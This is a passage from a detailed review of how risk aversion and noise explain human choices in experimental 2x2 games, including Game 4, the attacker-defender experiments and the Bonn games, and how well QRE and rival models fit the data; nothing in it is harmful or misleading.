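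Friedman proved that the problem extends beyond the logit formula to every regular QRE, meaning one in which players choose better actions more often and respond to any improvement in an action. Any such model must be affected by the scale of payoffs, by a constant added to all of them, or by both. If adding a constant makes no difference, the model can be nearly insensitive to scale only by predicting almost random play. Models with noisy beliefs avoid this problem. A Row player in game A who always chooses the better action plays Up whenever the believed chance of Left is above 10%, and multiplying Row's payoffs by four doesn't change that threshold. Cutting Row's payoff of 90 to 40 raises the threshold to 20%, so fewer beliefs exceed it and Row plays Up less often. Noisy beliefs can thus produce an own-payoff effect without a scale effect, even if nobody is risk-averse. The evidence on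 scale therefore counts against risk-neutral QRE but doesn't show that adding risk aversion is the right correction.

### Game 4

The new game gives each player a safe action and a risky one. Payoffs are in cents, with Row's first:

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Up (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Goeree and colleagues call this Game 4. If Row plays Up, Column gets 160 from Left and 10 from Right. If Row plays Down, Column gets 200 from Left and 370 from Right. If Row plays Up with probability p, Left averages 200 − 40p and Right averages 370 − 360p. The two are equal when p is 17/32, or 53%. For Row, Down is better than Up if Column plays Left more than 47% of the time. In the Nash equilibrium for risk-neutral players, Row plays Up and Column plays Right, each 53% of the time.

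Goeree and colleagues proved that noise cannot push Column's use of Right below half if both players are risk neutral. If Column played Right less than half the time, Down would be the better action for Row, so Row would play Down more than half the time. Row would then play Up less than half the time, which is below the 53% at which Column is indifferent, so Right would be the better action for Column. Column would therefore play Right more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

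This is the one-half rule applied once to each player. The argument works for logit or probit noise at any precision, even if Row and Column have different precisions. It also covers the rule that divides the payoff difference by its standard deviation. If people play Right less than half the time, neither ordinary noise nor extra noise about risky actions can fully explain their choices.

Goeree and colleagues proved that in a logit equilibrium of this game, with utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1, making the players more risk-averse always lowers the probability that Column plays Right. The effect on how often Row plays Up, the safe action, can go either way, so Column's behaviour is the clearer test of risk aversion. Risk aversion makes Up more attractive to Row, but it also leads Column to play Left more often, which makes Down more attractive.

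Six sessions took place at the University of Virginia, Caltech and Pasadena City College, each with 10 to 12 people who played ten rounds against randomly chosen opponents. Overall, Column players chose Right only 35% of the time, far from the risk-neutral prediction. Left was the majority choice in all six sessions, with shares of 68%, 72%, 56%, 72%, 52% and 68%, though the session at 52% was nearly tied. If each session had been equally likely to have a majority for Left or Right, the chance of a Left majority in all six would be 1 in 64.

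Column players gave up money by choosing Left 65% of the time. Row players chose Up 47% of the time, so Right paid Column players about 201 cents on average and Left about 181. The standard deviation of Right was about 180 cents, nine times that of Left. The riskier choice also paid more on average for Row players, and by a larger margin. Given how often Column players chose Left, Down averaged 244 cents and Up 186, yet Row players chose Down only 53% of the time.

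Risk aversion can explain why the two roles behaved so differently. The table shows the sure amount that a player with r = 0.44 would value as much as the risky action. For each safe action, the equivalent sure amount is almost exactly the action's average payoff.

| | Safe action, average | Risky action, average | Risky action, sure equivalent | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 186 | 244 | 194 | 53% |
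| Column | 181 | 201 | 145 | 35% |

Row's gamble has a 65% chance of paying 370, and it remains slightly better than the safe action after allowing for risk. Column's gamble has only a 53% chance of paying 370, which is not enough to compensate for the risk of getting 10.

### Estimates of risk aversion and noise

Goeree and colleagues estimated r and the noise parameter μ for each data set by finding the values that made the observed choices most likely. Standard errors are in brackets.

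| Data | r | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs, three versions | 0.42 (0.06) | 0.010 (0.003) |
| Game 4 | 0.44 (0.07) | 0.150 (0.060) |
| Games A to D | 0.43 (0.02) | 0.042 (0.004) |

The estimates of r are similar, and all are close to 0.5, the value for square-root utility. Goeree and Holt estimated 0.44 from 37 matrix games that people played only once, and estimates from auctions are of similar size. The value of 0.42 in the first row suggests that paying people in lottery tickets did not make them risk neutral.

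The noise estimates differ by a factor of 15. Goeree and colleagues suggest that differences in payoff scales, subject pools and procedures explain the gap. Some sessions ran on computers and others by hand, and the subjects earning lottery tickets chose how to mix their actions rather than picking one action at a time. These explanations may be right, but someone who wants to predict behaviour in a new game can then reuse only the estimate of r and has little idea what to assume about noise.

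The model's close fit to Game 4 is not very informative because, as Beggs points out, it has two parameters and only two frequencies to match, so it can reproduce them almost perfectly. The failure of the risk-neutral QRE is more informative. It fits these data best when both players flip coins, with a log-likelihood of about −471 (values closer to zero mean a better fit). Allowing for risk aversion raises this to about −455. The estimate of r also agrees with estimates from other games, which supports the model because the fitting procedure does not force this agreement.

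The three estimates of r agree to within 0.02 partly by luck. Turocy generated 30 artificial data sets of 100 rounds each from the fitted model of Game 4 and estimated r from each one. The true value was 0.44, but the estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The real experiment had 340 pairs of choices, which should reduce the standard deviation to about 0.08, close to the reported standard error. With errors that large, the three estimates would normally differ by more than they do. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because each person made ten choices and people differ. When Goeree and colleagues allowed r to vary between individuals in Game 4, its estimated mean was 0.55 and its variance 0.40, which implies that some people were risk-seeking and others extremely risk-averse.

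The published article also contains an error. It reports a log-likelihood of −5898.8 for games A to D, but Beggs notes that even a model that matched every frequency exactly could reach only −5911.4. The working paper gives −5929.0, which is close to Beggs's own estimate. His estimate of r is the same, 0.43.

### Why neither part is enough alone

A model with noise but no risk aversion overstates the own-payoff effect, and its predicted probability that Column plays Right in Game 4 is on the wrong side of one half. With risk aversion but no noise, the problem is that a player's risk aversion changes only the opponent's choice probabilities in a mixed equilibrium (Engelmann, 2003, *Risk Aversion Pays in the Class of 2 x 2 Games*).

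In the games with an own-payoff effect, Column's payoffs take only two values, so Row must play Up exactly half the time to keep Column indifferent, however risk-averse Column is. Risk aversion can account for much of what Column does. With r at 0.43, the mixed equilibrium has Column playing Left 22% of the time in game A and 31% in game D, close to the observed 24% and 33%. But it cannot explain why Row chose Up 64% and 55% of the time.

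In Game 4, risk aversion can change both players' frequencies, but no single value of r fits both. With r at 0.44 and no noise, the model predicts that Column plays Left 63% of the time (65% observed), but that Row plays Up only 37% of the time (47% observed). Matching Row's frequency exactly would require Column players to have an r of about 0.17, and matching Column's would require Row players to have an r of about 0.5. A model with different risk attitudes for the two roles could fit perfectly without noise, but there is no obvious reason for people to be more risk-averse as Row than as Column. Adding noise solves the problem by moving Row's predicted frequency back towards half.

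Engelmann uses the same logic to show that a player can earn more money by being risk-averse. In games where the payoffs are ordered as in Game 4, a risk-averse Row requires Column to play Left more often, and Left is better for Row whichever action Row takes. At the observed frequencies in Game 4, both roles earned more than the 179 cents a round that each would average in the risk-neutral equilibrium. Row averaged 217 and Column 188, even though Column players lost money by choosing Left given what Row players were doing.

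### Other explanations of the safe choices

People may distort probabilities rather than have curved utility, for instance by treating a 10% chance as if it were larger. Goeree and colleagues tested this alternative by replacing risk aversion with a function that distorts the probability of the other player choosing the safe action. A single parameter, δ, controls the distortion. At δ = 1 there is none, and below 1 people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, as earlier research on gambles had found.

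For the lottery-ticket games, this model fits about as well as the one with risk aversion (log-likelihoods of −2075.1 and −2071.9, respectively). But the estimate of δ is 1.32, so people would have to underweight small probabilities. When X is 9, Row is less attracted to Up than a risk-neutral player should be, and Up pays off only if Column chooses Left, which is the less likely choice. The model can explain Row's behavior only if Row underweights the probability of Left, because overweighting it would make Up even more attractive. This version of probability weighting is therefore hard to reconcile with the findings that motivated it.

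Wrong beliefs are a more serious alternative explanation in Game 4. A risk-neutral Column should choose Left if the chance of Up is above 53%, and the actual frequency was 47%. Overestimating Up by only 7 percentage points would therefore make the safe choice correct. Noisy but unbiased beliefs cannot explain a majority of Left choices. If Column's beliefs are equally likely to fall above or below 47%, fewer than half of them will be above 53%, so Column will still choose Right more than half the time. This agrees with Friedman's general result that unbiased noisy beliefs allow exactly the same choice frequencies as regular QRE within any one of these games. To explain the choices, Column players would have to share a bias towards expecting Up. The experiment did not measure their beliefs, so it cannot exclude this.

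Column players may also choose their safe action, Left, out of concern for Row. Given Row's choices, Left gives Row 290 cents on average and Right gives about 80, so a Column player who valued Row's money at even a tenth of their own would prefer Left. But simple altruism does not fit Row's behaviour. Down earns Row more money and is also much better for Column, so altruistic Row players should choose it most of the time. Row players actually chose it only 53% of the time.

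A model in which players dislike inequality fits better. Suppose both players count each cent of difference between their payoffs as a loss of 0.33 cents, whichever of them is ahead. At the observed frequencies, Left is then better for Column by about 31 cents and Down is better for Row by about 6 cents. A logit rule with μ at about 50 cents gives 65% Left and 53% Down, the same frequencies as in the experiment. The model has two parameters to match two numbers, so its fit is no more impressive than that of the risk-averse model, but it shows that Game 4 alone does not identify risk aversion.

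### Lottery choices by the same people

The lottery task helps here because it has no opponent. Everyone who played Game 4, along with a dozen others, chose ten times between two lotteries made from that game's payoffs. The safe lottery paid 200 or 160 cents, and the risky one paid 370 or 10. The probability of the better outcome was the same in both lotteries and rose from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The experimenters then picked one of the ten choices at random and paid its result. Subjects in Virginia did the lottery task before playing the game, and the others did it afterwards.

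A risk-neutral person would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one, since the two lotteries have equal average payoffs when the chance of the higher payoff is 47%. Subjects chose the safe lottery 5.4 times on average, with session averages between 5.2 and 5.6. The most common number of safe choices was six, made by 32% of subjects, which corresponds to an r between 0.36 and 0.64. About 14% of subjects were risk-seeking, and 16% were close to risk neutral. A logit model fitted to all 800 choices gave an r of 0.31, with a standard error of 0.03.

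These subjects knew the probabilities and affected nobody else's payoff, so neither wrong beliefs about an opponent nor dislike of inequality can explain their choices. An r of 0.31 is also large enough to explain the direction of Column's behaviour in the game, because it makes Left the better action whenever Row plays Up more than 42% of the time, and Row players played Up 47% of the time.

Goeree and colleagues also used the estimates of both r and noise from the lottery task to predict play in Game 4. The predicted frequencies were close to the observed ones, with slightly too little use of Left. This match is the study's best evidence for the risk-averse model, because they fitted neither parameter to Game 4. It is a demanding test of whether people treat an opponent's choice like a known risk, but it covers only one set of payoffs, which the subjects saw in both tasks.

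Fitting the model directly to Game 4 gives a higher r of 0.44. The difference from the lottery estimate is about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance, or it could reflect the motives that the lottery task leaves out. A Column player with an r of 0.31 who also disliked inequality, or who somewhat overestimated how often Row would play Up, would appear more risk-averse in a model that allows for neither.

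## Later games and rival models fitted to the same data

Game 4 produced only two choice frequencies, which a model with two parameters can match almost automatically. Later experiments used several versions of a game, so one set of parameters has to fit more frequencies. Researchers have also fitted rival models, some with no random term, to the older data.

### The attacker-defender game

Holt, Sahu and Smith (2022), in *An experimental analysis of risk effects in attacker‐defender games*, had pairs of people play this game for money, with the defender's payoff first:

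| | Wait | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| High alert | 1, 1 | 1, 1 − C |
| Low alert | 4, 1 | −2, 7 − C |

The cost of attacking, C, was 1, 3 or 5. Each pair played 30 rounds together at the same cost. Both players have a safe action that pays 1 whatever the other does.

A risk-neutral defender is indifferent when the attacker attacks half the time, because 4 and −2 average 1. The attack cost does not appear in the defender's payoffs, so it does not affect the attack rate in the mixed equilibrium. Risk aversion lowers the equilibrium attack rate, but by the same amount at every cost. In the experiment, people attacked less often when attacking cost more, which is another own-payoff effect. Holt and colleagues found that a model with both risk aversion and noise explained the choices best.

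The version with a cost of 3 helps separate the two. Attacking then pays −2 or 4, which also averages 1. If both players choose each action half the time, both are indifferent, so the logit rule gives one half again. Risk-neutral logit QRE therefore predicts 50% for both players at any precision, and a systematic departure from 50% must have another cause.

James Bland reanalysed the last 15 rounds in an online textbook chapter, *Some more extensions to the logit quantal response equilibrium model*. He used CARA utility because some payoffs are negative, and estimated an r of 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Someone with this r would value an even chance of winning $4 or losing $2 about the same as a certain loss of 13 cents, although the gamble gains one dollar on average. The table shows the attack rates implied by his average estimates.

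| Attack cost | Risk-neutral Nash | Risk-averse Nash | Risk-neutral QRE | Risk-averse QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 66% | 47% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 50% | 29% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 34% | 15% |

Noise makes the attack rate fall as the cost rises, and risk aversion lowers it at every cost. In *Bilateral Conflict*, Holt and Palfrey (2022) found further evidence for the role of noise, using an experiment with two kinds of attack. When they made one kind more effective by the same amount against either defence, people used it more often. QRE predicts this increase even without risk aversion, whereas the mixed equilibrium predicts no change.

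The precision estimate in Bland's risk-averse model is harder to reuse than r because it depends on the payoff levels in his program. The program subtracts 3 from every defender payoff and 2 from every attacker payoff in the matrix above. This doesn't affect a risk-neutral player's choices, but it makes a CARA player's choices less noisy, for the same reason that adding 10 to every payoff made Row's choices noisier in the earlier example. With the same estimates and the matrix as printed, the model would predict an attack rate of 34% at a cost of 3, instead of 29%.

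### Differences between pairs

In the models above, everyone in the same role and treatment has the same choice probabilities. Bland let each player's probability vary around the equilibrium value. He modelled the log odds of each player's choice as normally distributed around the equilibrium log odds, and estimated the standard deviation, σ.

He compared models by their marginal likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. Extra parameters do not automatically raise it. The table shows how much each change raised the log marginal likelihood above that of the risk-neutral QRE.

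| Change to the risk-neutral QRE | Gain |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion, the same for everyone | 50.1 |
| Players vary around a risk-neutral equilibrium | 47.0 |
| Both | 62.8 |
| Each person has their own r | 61.3 |
| Each person has their own r and precision | 61.2 |

Allowing for unexplained differences between players improves the fit almost as much as risk aversion does. Once the model includes these differences, adding risk aversion raises the log marginal likelihood by 15.8, compared with 50.1 when it is added to the basic model. The data are still about seven million times more probable with risk aversion than without it, so the case for risk aversion holds, but it is much weaker than the comparison with the basic model suggests.

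The basic model exaggerates the evidence because it treats 15 choices by one person as independent draws from a probability that everyone shares. If one attacker nearly always waits, the model counts this as 15 separate pieces of evidence for a low attack rate, though the choices may reflect one person's habit or one pair's history. Adding risk aversion to the model can then improve the fit partly by accounting for a few consistent people.

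Risk aversion explains part of the variation. Without risk aversion in the model, σ is 1.02, so if the equilibrium probability is 50%, about two-thirds of players have probabilities between 27% and 73%. Adding it lowers σ to 0.67 and narrows that range to 34% to 66%.

The data provide little evidence about what the remaining differences are. A model that gives each person their own r fits nearly as well as one that leaves the variation unexplained. Its estimates of r have a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so about one person in ten would be risk-seeking. The same variation could come from differences in beliefs, in learning or in how the members of a pair had treated each other during the first 15 rounds.

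A second measure estimates how well each model would predict a participant left out of the fitting. The model with variation alone scores better on it than the model with risk aversion alone (−646.5 against −655.7). Bland trusts the marginal likelihoods more, because the software gave warnings when it calculated the second measure. The model with both risk aversion and variation scores best on both measures.

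### Paired games that differ in risk

Twelve games from Bonn allow a more direct test. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, had 864 students play one game each for 200 rounds, in groups of eight with randomly changing opponents. Games 1 to 6 are constant-sum, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Each has a partner among games 7 to 12. Here are games 1 and 7, with Row's payoff first:

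| Game 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

| Game 7 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

In game 7, Row gets 4 more than in game 1 whenever Column plays Right, and Column gets 4 more whenever Row plays Up. Players can't affect their own bonus, so it adds the same amount to the expected payoff of both their actions and leaves the Nash equilibrium and the risk-neutral logit QRE unchanged. But it makes Up safer for Row and Down riskier. Up pays Row 10 or 0 in game 1 and 10 or 4 in game 7, while Down pays 9 or 10 in game 1 and 9 or 14 in game 7. The pairs therefore provide the kind of test that Sandomirskiy and colleagues' theorem suggests.

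Beggs compared play within each pair of games. The table gives percentages for the constant-sum game first and its partner second, along with the use of Up predicted by his fitted risk-averse QRE.

| Games | Bonus | Up, observed | Up, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 4 | 8, 14 | 4, 6 | 69, 56 |
| 2 and 8 | 3 | 22, 25 | 15, 17 | 53, 59 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 16, 25 | 16, 18 | 79, 83 |
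| 4 and 10 | 2 | 29, 37 | 28, 29 | 74, 70 |
| 5 and 11 | 2 | 33, 33 | 31, 33 | 66, 65 |
| 6 and 12 | 2 | 45, 44 | 44, 46 | 60, 60 |

(For game 3, Selten and Chmura printed 20% Up, not 16%.)

Beggs rejected the hypothesis of equal play in the first four pairs but not in the last two. In all four of those pairs, row players chose Up more often in the partner game, as risk aversion predicts. However, the sizes of the changes do not fit the model well. It predicts an increase of about two percentage points in every pair, while the observed changes range from a rise of nine points to a slight fall.

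Beggs's tests treat the 86,400 pairs of choices as independent, and he warns that correlated play could exaggerate the differences. If each group of eight counts as one observation, the difference between games 1 and 7 is more than four times what the variation between groups would typically produce. For the next three pairs of games, the difference is only about twice what that variation would typically produce.

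Selten and Chmura chose this design to compare constant-sum games, which leave no room for cooperation, with similar games that allow it, not to study risk. In game 7, Row can do Column a favour by playing Up, and Column can return it by playing Right. Both actions were more common there, so the clearest difference in the data has a plausible explanation that does not involve risk.

### Why the estimate of risk aversion is so low

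Beggs's estimate of r for all twelve games is 0.16, far below the roughly 0.43 from the earlier experiments. Results from individual games suggest that this estimate understates how often people favoured the safer action.

In game 8, Left always pays Column 7, while Right pays 16 if Row plays Up and 5 if Row plays Down. Row players chose Up 25% of the time, so Right averaged 7.75. Column players still chose Left 59% of the time, which symmetric noise around expected payoffs cannot explain. In game 10, they chose a sure 6 over a gamble averaging 6.03 about 70% of the time. In games 2 and 7, Column players also chose the safer action more than half the time, even though the riskier one paid more on average.

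These choices are evidence of risk aversion, but the fitted model can produce them with little of it because it mispredicts Row's behaviour. It predicts that Row plays Up only 17% of the time in game 8. Right would then average 6.9, less than the certain 7 from Left, so even a risk-neutral Column would mostly choose Left.

Column players may have made the same mistake. A risk-neutral Column player who thought that Row played Up less than 18% of the time should choose Left. But Column players saw their opponent's choice after each of the 200 rounds, so a lasting error of seven percentage points is less plausible than it was in Game 4, which lasted ten rounds. They may also have chosen Left because they disliked inequality, since the two players' payoffs in Game 8 differ by an average of 1.25 points under Left and 7.75 under Right.

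Selten and Chmura modelled risk with loss aversion instead of smooth curvature. For each player, they calculated the highest payoff that a single action can guarantee, then halved the part of any payoff above that level. In game 3, for example, Row can guarantee 7 by playing Down, so a payoff of 10 counts as 8.5, and payoffs below 7 count in full. They used these adjusted payoffs in impulse balance equilibrium, a theory in which players shift towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round until the pulls in each direction balance.

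They reported that impulse balance fitted best of the five theories and that QRE did better only than Nash. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment with the same title, corrected errors in the calculations and found that Nash fitted worst and the other four fitted about equally well. In data from earlier experiments, QRE and two other theories did better than impulse balance once they included loss aversion, as impulse balance does.

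In their reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but showed that this did not hold in the Bonn games. There, loss aversion improved QRE's fit in the six non-constant-sum games and worsened it in the six constant-sum games. Beggs's results show a similar split. Adding risk aversion to QRE raises the log-likelihood by 284 in games 7 to 12 alone but by only 119 in all twelve games together, so the parameters that suit one set of games evidently do not suit the other.

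Choice frequencies may also be unable to distinguish loss aversion from ordinary risk aversion. In Game 4, each player can guarantee 160 cents. If loss aversion is modeled by counting gains above 160 cents at half value, the mixed equilibrium has Left at 64% and Up at 36%. Ordinary risk aversion, modeled by CRRA utility with r = 0.44, gives nearly the same frequencies, 63% and 37%.

### Hedging against noise

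Beggs's main purpose was to compare QRE with second-order expected utility, in which players mix deliberately to hedge against the opponent's choice. His version has no random term and only one parameter, ε, which measures how strongly players dislike risk from the opponent. For the games with an own-payoff effect, its equilibrium has an explicit formula:

odds of Up = X^(ε(1−ε)/(1+ε²))

odds of Left = X^(−(1−ε)/(1+ε²))

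X, the ratio of Row's two possible prizes, is either 9 or 4. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by four does not change this ratio, so the model predicts the same behaviour in games A, B and C. With ε at 0.41, it predicts 61% Up and 25% Left in all three. The observed frequencies were 59% to 64% for Up and 24% to 26% for Left. The model therefore avoids most of the scale problem that QRE has with these games, even when QRE includes risk aversion.

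The next table gives log-likelihoods. The last column shows the highest value possible for any model that assigns one choice probability to each role in each game. A model would reach this value by matching every observed frequency exactly.

| Data | Risk-neutral QRE | Risk-averse QRE | Second-order utility | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 4 and 9 | −1247.6 | −1238.6 | −1239.3 | −1238.1 |
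| Games A to D | −6287.6 | −5926.8 | −5918.1 | −5911.4 |
| Game 4 | −480.4 | −455.2 | −457.0 | −455.2 |
| Selten and Chmura | −102,116 | −101,997 | −107,294 | about −100,850 |

In the first three rows, risk-averse QRE and second-order utility both come close to the maximum, but second-order utility uses one parameter instead of two. Beggs therefore also used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Second-order utility does better on this criterion in all three data sets, though the difference is large only for games A to D. A separate test found no significant difference between the two models in any of the three.

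The published article by Goeree and colleagues reports an impossible log-likelihood of −5898.8, which would make risk-averse QRE fit games A to D better than second-order utility. With Beggs's corrected figure, risk-averse QRE fits worse. Friedman's independent estimate of −5925.7 is close to Beggs's.

Beggs's log-likelihood of −480.4 for risk-neutral QRE in Game 4 also needs correcting, because the model reaches a better value, −471.3, when both players choose each action with equal probability. The correction doesn't change the ranking.

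The Bonn games reverse the result for second-order utility. In a constant-sum game, a player's equilibrium mixture gives the same average payoff whatever the opponent does. In game 1, for instance, a Row who plays Up one time in eleven averages 9.09 against both Left and Right. This leaves no uncertainty about the average payoff to hedge against, so the model predicts the Nash equilibrium exactly, with Column playing Left 91% of the time. Column players chose it 69% of the time. Choosing Right cost them only 0.13 points on average, about a fifth of a euro cent, and QRE predicts frequent errors when the loss is that small.

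Adding risk aversion to QRE does not improve the fit much in the Bonn games either. It closes only about 9% of the gap between the likelihood of risk-neutral QRE and the highest possible likelihood, compared with 96% in games A to D.

### Do the parameters stay the same?

A parameter for people's attitude to risk should change little between similar games. Beggs tested this by refitting each model with separate parameters for each game and checking whether the fit improved more than expected by chance.

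Fitting separate parameters for each game did not significantly improve any of the three models in the two Ochs games. In games A to D, it raised the log-likelihood of second-order utility by only 0.5, which is easily explained by chance. Risk-neutral QRE gained 100, and its precision ranged from 0.75 in game B to 7.33 in game D. Risk-averse QRE gained 15, and its precision ranged from 1.15 to 3.91. Risk aversion therefore removes much of the instability but not all of it. The gain of 15 is statistically significant but too small to justify the extra parameters under the Bayesian criterion.

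None of the three models fit games 7 to 12 well with the same parameters across games. Allowing separate parameters for each game raised the log-likelihood by 405 for risk-neutral QRE, 487 for risk-averse QRE and 688 for second-order utility. Correlated choices may again exaggerate the significance, but these are large changes in fit. The second-order utility parameter was stable across four versions of one game but not across these six games, which have more varied payoffs.

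Selten, Chmura and Goerg point out that estimates of QRE's precision in their exchange with Brunner and colleagues ranged from 0 to 3.62. How much this variation counts against QRE depends on what precision represents. Beggs reports the view of Brunner and colleagues that it may reflect how people see a particular game, so there is no reason to expect the same value in every game. He finds this reasonable for very different games but not for similar ones played by the same groups. Selten, Chmura and Goerg object that if researchers adjust the parameter after seeing the data, the model describes the results but does not predict them.

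### The fit to 13 games

The broadest claim about fit comes from *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*. Mazumdar and colleagues report that their risk-averse QRE can reproduce average play to within 1% in 13 games (Game 4 and the twelve Bonn games). They present this as evidence that the equilibria their learning algorithms can find are varied enough to capture human behaviour.

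Each game provides two frequencies, one for each player. Mazumdar and colleagues choose a degree of risk aversion and a level of noise for each player, separately for every game. This makes four parameters per game, or 52 parameters for 26 frequencies across the 13 games. They also try two combinations of risk measure and noise function. With this much freedom, a close match is not evidence that people are risk-averse.

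A simpler model, a risk-neutral logit with a separate precision for each player, can exactly reproduce the choice frequencies in eight of the twelve Bonn games with half as many parameters. It can do so because both players in those games chose the better-paying action more than half the time. In game 1, for example, it requires a precision of about 1.0 for Row and 6.1 for Column. Ordinary noise fails to explain only games 2, 7, 8 and 10, along with Game 4.

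Mazumdar and colleagues' guarantee that their algorithms find an equilibrium applies only when noise and risk aversion are large enough in combination, so less noise is needed when players are more risk-averse. The fits show only that the model can fit the observed frequencies with parameters that meet this condition. Testing whether the model describes how people play would require using one set of parameters for all 13 games, or estimating parameters from some games and using them to predict the others.

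## Experiments that add random variation to payoffs

In the Bonn games, the riskiness of each action changed only as a side effect of comparing two types of game. Experimenters can also change it deliberately by replacing a fixed payoff with a lottery that has the same average. Economists call this mean-preserving noise. Risk-neutral players who understand the game should ignore it. Risk-averse players should, from the first round, avoid whichever action has become riskier. People who learn from experience may take longer to change their behaviour, because noisy payoffs make it harder to tell which action is better. This can raise or lower the use of an action, depending on what players would otherwise have learned.

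### A prisoner's dilemma with lottery payoffs

Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), in *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, used the following prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in cents:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10.5, 10.5 | 0.5, 17.5 |
| Defect | 17.5, 0.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Defecting pays 7 cents more than cooperating whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Some participants received these amounts. For others, each number was the percentage chance of winning $1, which kept the average payoffs the same, and each player had a separate draw. A control group received the fixed amounts and saw the results of two lotteries that did not affect their pay. Everyone saw the matrix and learned the other player's choice after each round.

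In the first experiment, 172 people played 200 rounds, with a new partner each time. Cooperation began at a similar rate in the fixed and lottery versions. It fell to about 10% within 20 rounds with fixed payoffs, but took 180 rounds to fall that far with lottery payoffs. The control group, who saw random results that did not affect their earnings, behaved like the group with fixed payoffs, so the randomness had to affect what people earned to slow the decline in cooperation.

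Risk aversion does not predict this delay. Each lottery pays $1 or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money to less should want the higher chance of winning, and therefore defect in every round, however much they dislike risk.

### How noise hides the better action

Suppose a player ignores the matrix, tries each action ten times and compares the winnings. With fixed payoffs and a partner who always makes the same choice, one try of each action would reveal the 7-cent difference. With lotteries, the better action often fails to come out ahead:

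| Partner | Defecting ahead | Tied | Cooperating ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| Always defects | 52% | 45% | 2% |

Most ties against a defector happen because neither action has won anything. Against a cooperator, the player would need about 145 tries of each action for defecting to be ahead 95% of the time, which is more than the 200 rounds allow.

If the player picks the action that is ahead and tosses a coin after a tie, they defect 67% of the time against a cooperator. If the lotteries instead paid $5 with a fifth of the probability, the average payoffs would be the same, but the player would defect only 56% of the time. Psychologists call this shift towards random choice the payoff variability effect. It makes people choose the better action less often, so it can look like risk aversion when the better action is the risky one.

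The effect need not be permanent. *Learning in Games with Noisy Payoff Observations* (2014) mathematically analyzes rules under which players respond to each action's accumulated payoffs. It builds on earlier results showing that players who follow one such rule, exponential learning, can filter out the noise and end up roughly where they would have without it. Bereby-Meyer and Roth's first experiment fits this pattern, since both groups eventually cooperated about 10% of the time.

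### When people have to learn to cooperate

In the second experiment, 198 people played 20 sets of ten rounds of the same game, keeping one partner for each set and changing partners between sets. Partners who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection, and earlier experiments had found that people learn to cooperate early in a set and defect near its end. Slow learning should therefore reduce cooperation in the early rounds, although it increased cooperation in the first experiment.

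The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated.

| Payoffs | Round 1, first set | Round 1, last set | Round 10, first set | Round 10, last set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 61 | 93 | 22 | 7 |
| Fixed, with irrelevant lotteries | 61 | 92 | 26 | 4 |
| Lotteries | 40 | 48 | 40 | 10 |

With lottery payoffs, people hardly learned to cooperate in the first round of a set. Cooperation rose in one experiment and fell in the other, which Bereby-Meyer and Roth argue favours slow learning over risk aversion. If variance made cooperation less attractive, cooperation should have fallen in both.

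This argument rules out a simple dislike of cooperating under risk, but a logit rule applied to certainty equivalents could also produce both results. For example, suppose a player with CARA utility values an even chance of $1 at 32 cents. Turning the payoffs into lotteries then reduces this player's gain from defecting (from 7 cents to about 4) and the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (from 3 cents to less than 2). Under the logit rule, these smaller differences make choices noisier in both experiments.

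The timing of the changes counts against this explanation. A logit rule that gives 10% cooperation with fixed payoffs in the first experiment gives nearly 25% with lotteries, so cooperation with lotteries should have stayed at that level. Instead, it kept falling to about 10%.

People also reacted to their own luck. After both players had cooperated, a player who won the lottery cooperated again 83% of the time, compared with 68% for a player who lost. In the control group, where the lotteries paid nothing, the figures were 87% and 85%. A lost draw contains no information about the partner or the game, so a player who only calculated expected utility from the matrix would have no reason to respond to it. Envy of a luckier partner does not explain the response. When Bereby-Meyer and Roth looked at cases where both players had cooperated and the partner had won, players who had lost cooperated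 again 79% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had also won.

Learning cannot explain everything in the second experiment. In the first round, before anyone had seen a lottery result, 61% of the 74 people with fixed payoffs cooperated, compared with 40% of the 52 people with lotteries. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Bereby-Meyer and Roth reply that the gap between conditions remains when they compare only sessions that started at 50% cooperation, but only three sessions did, two with fixed payoffs and one with lotteries. Some people may have disliked cooperating for an uncertain reward from the start.

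### Adding a constant to every payoff

Adding a constant to every payoff, or subtracting one, can also affect how fast people learn. *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) describes an experiment in which people guessed 500 times which of two events would happen. One event had a 70% chance every time, so the best policy was always to guess that one. In one condition, a right guess paid 4 points and a wrong guess paid 0. The other two conditions subtracted 2 or 4 points from both payoffs. People guessed the more likely event more often in the two conditions where they could lose points.

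Neither risk aversion nor payoff variability predicts this difference. Subtracting a constant from the payoffs leaves their variance unchanged, and when only two payoffs are possible, everyone should prefer a higher chance of the better one, whatever their attitude to risk.

Erev and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a game. Twenty-eight pairs played 500 rounds without seeing the payoff matrix, and each player either won or lost each round. When a win was worth 1 point and a loss 0, players chose the action with the better past record 63.2% of the time. When a win was worth 0.5 and a loss −0.5, they did so 67.9% of the time. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

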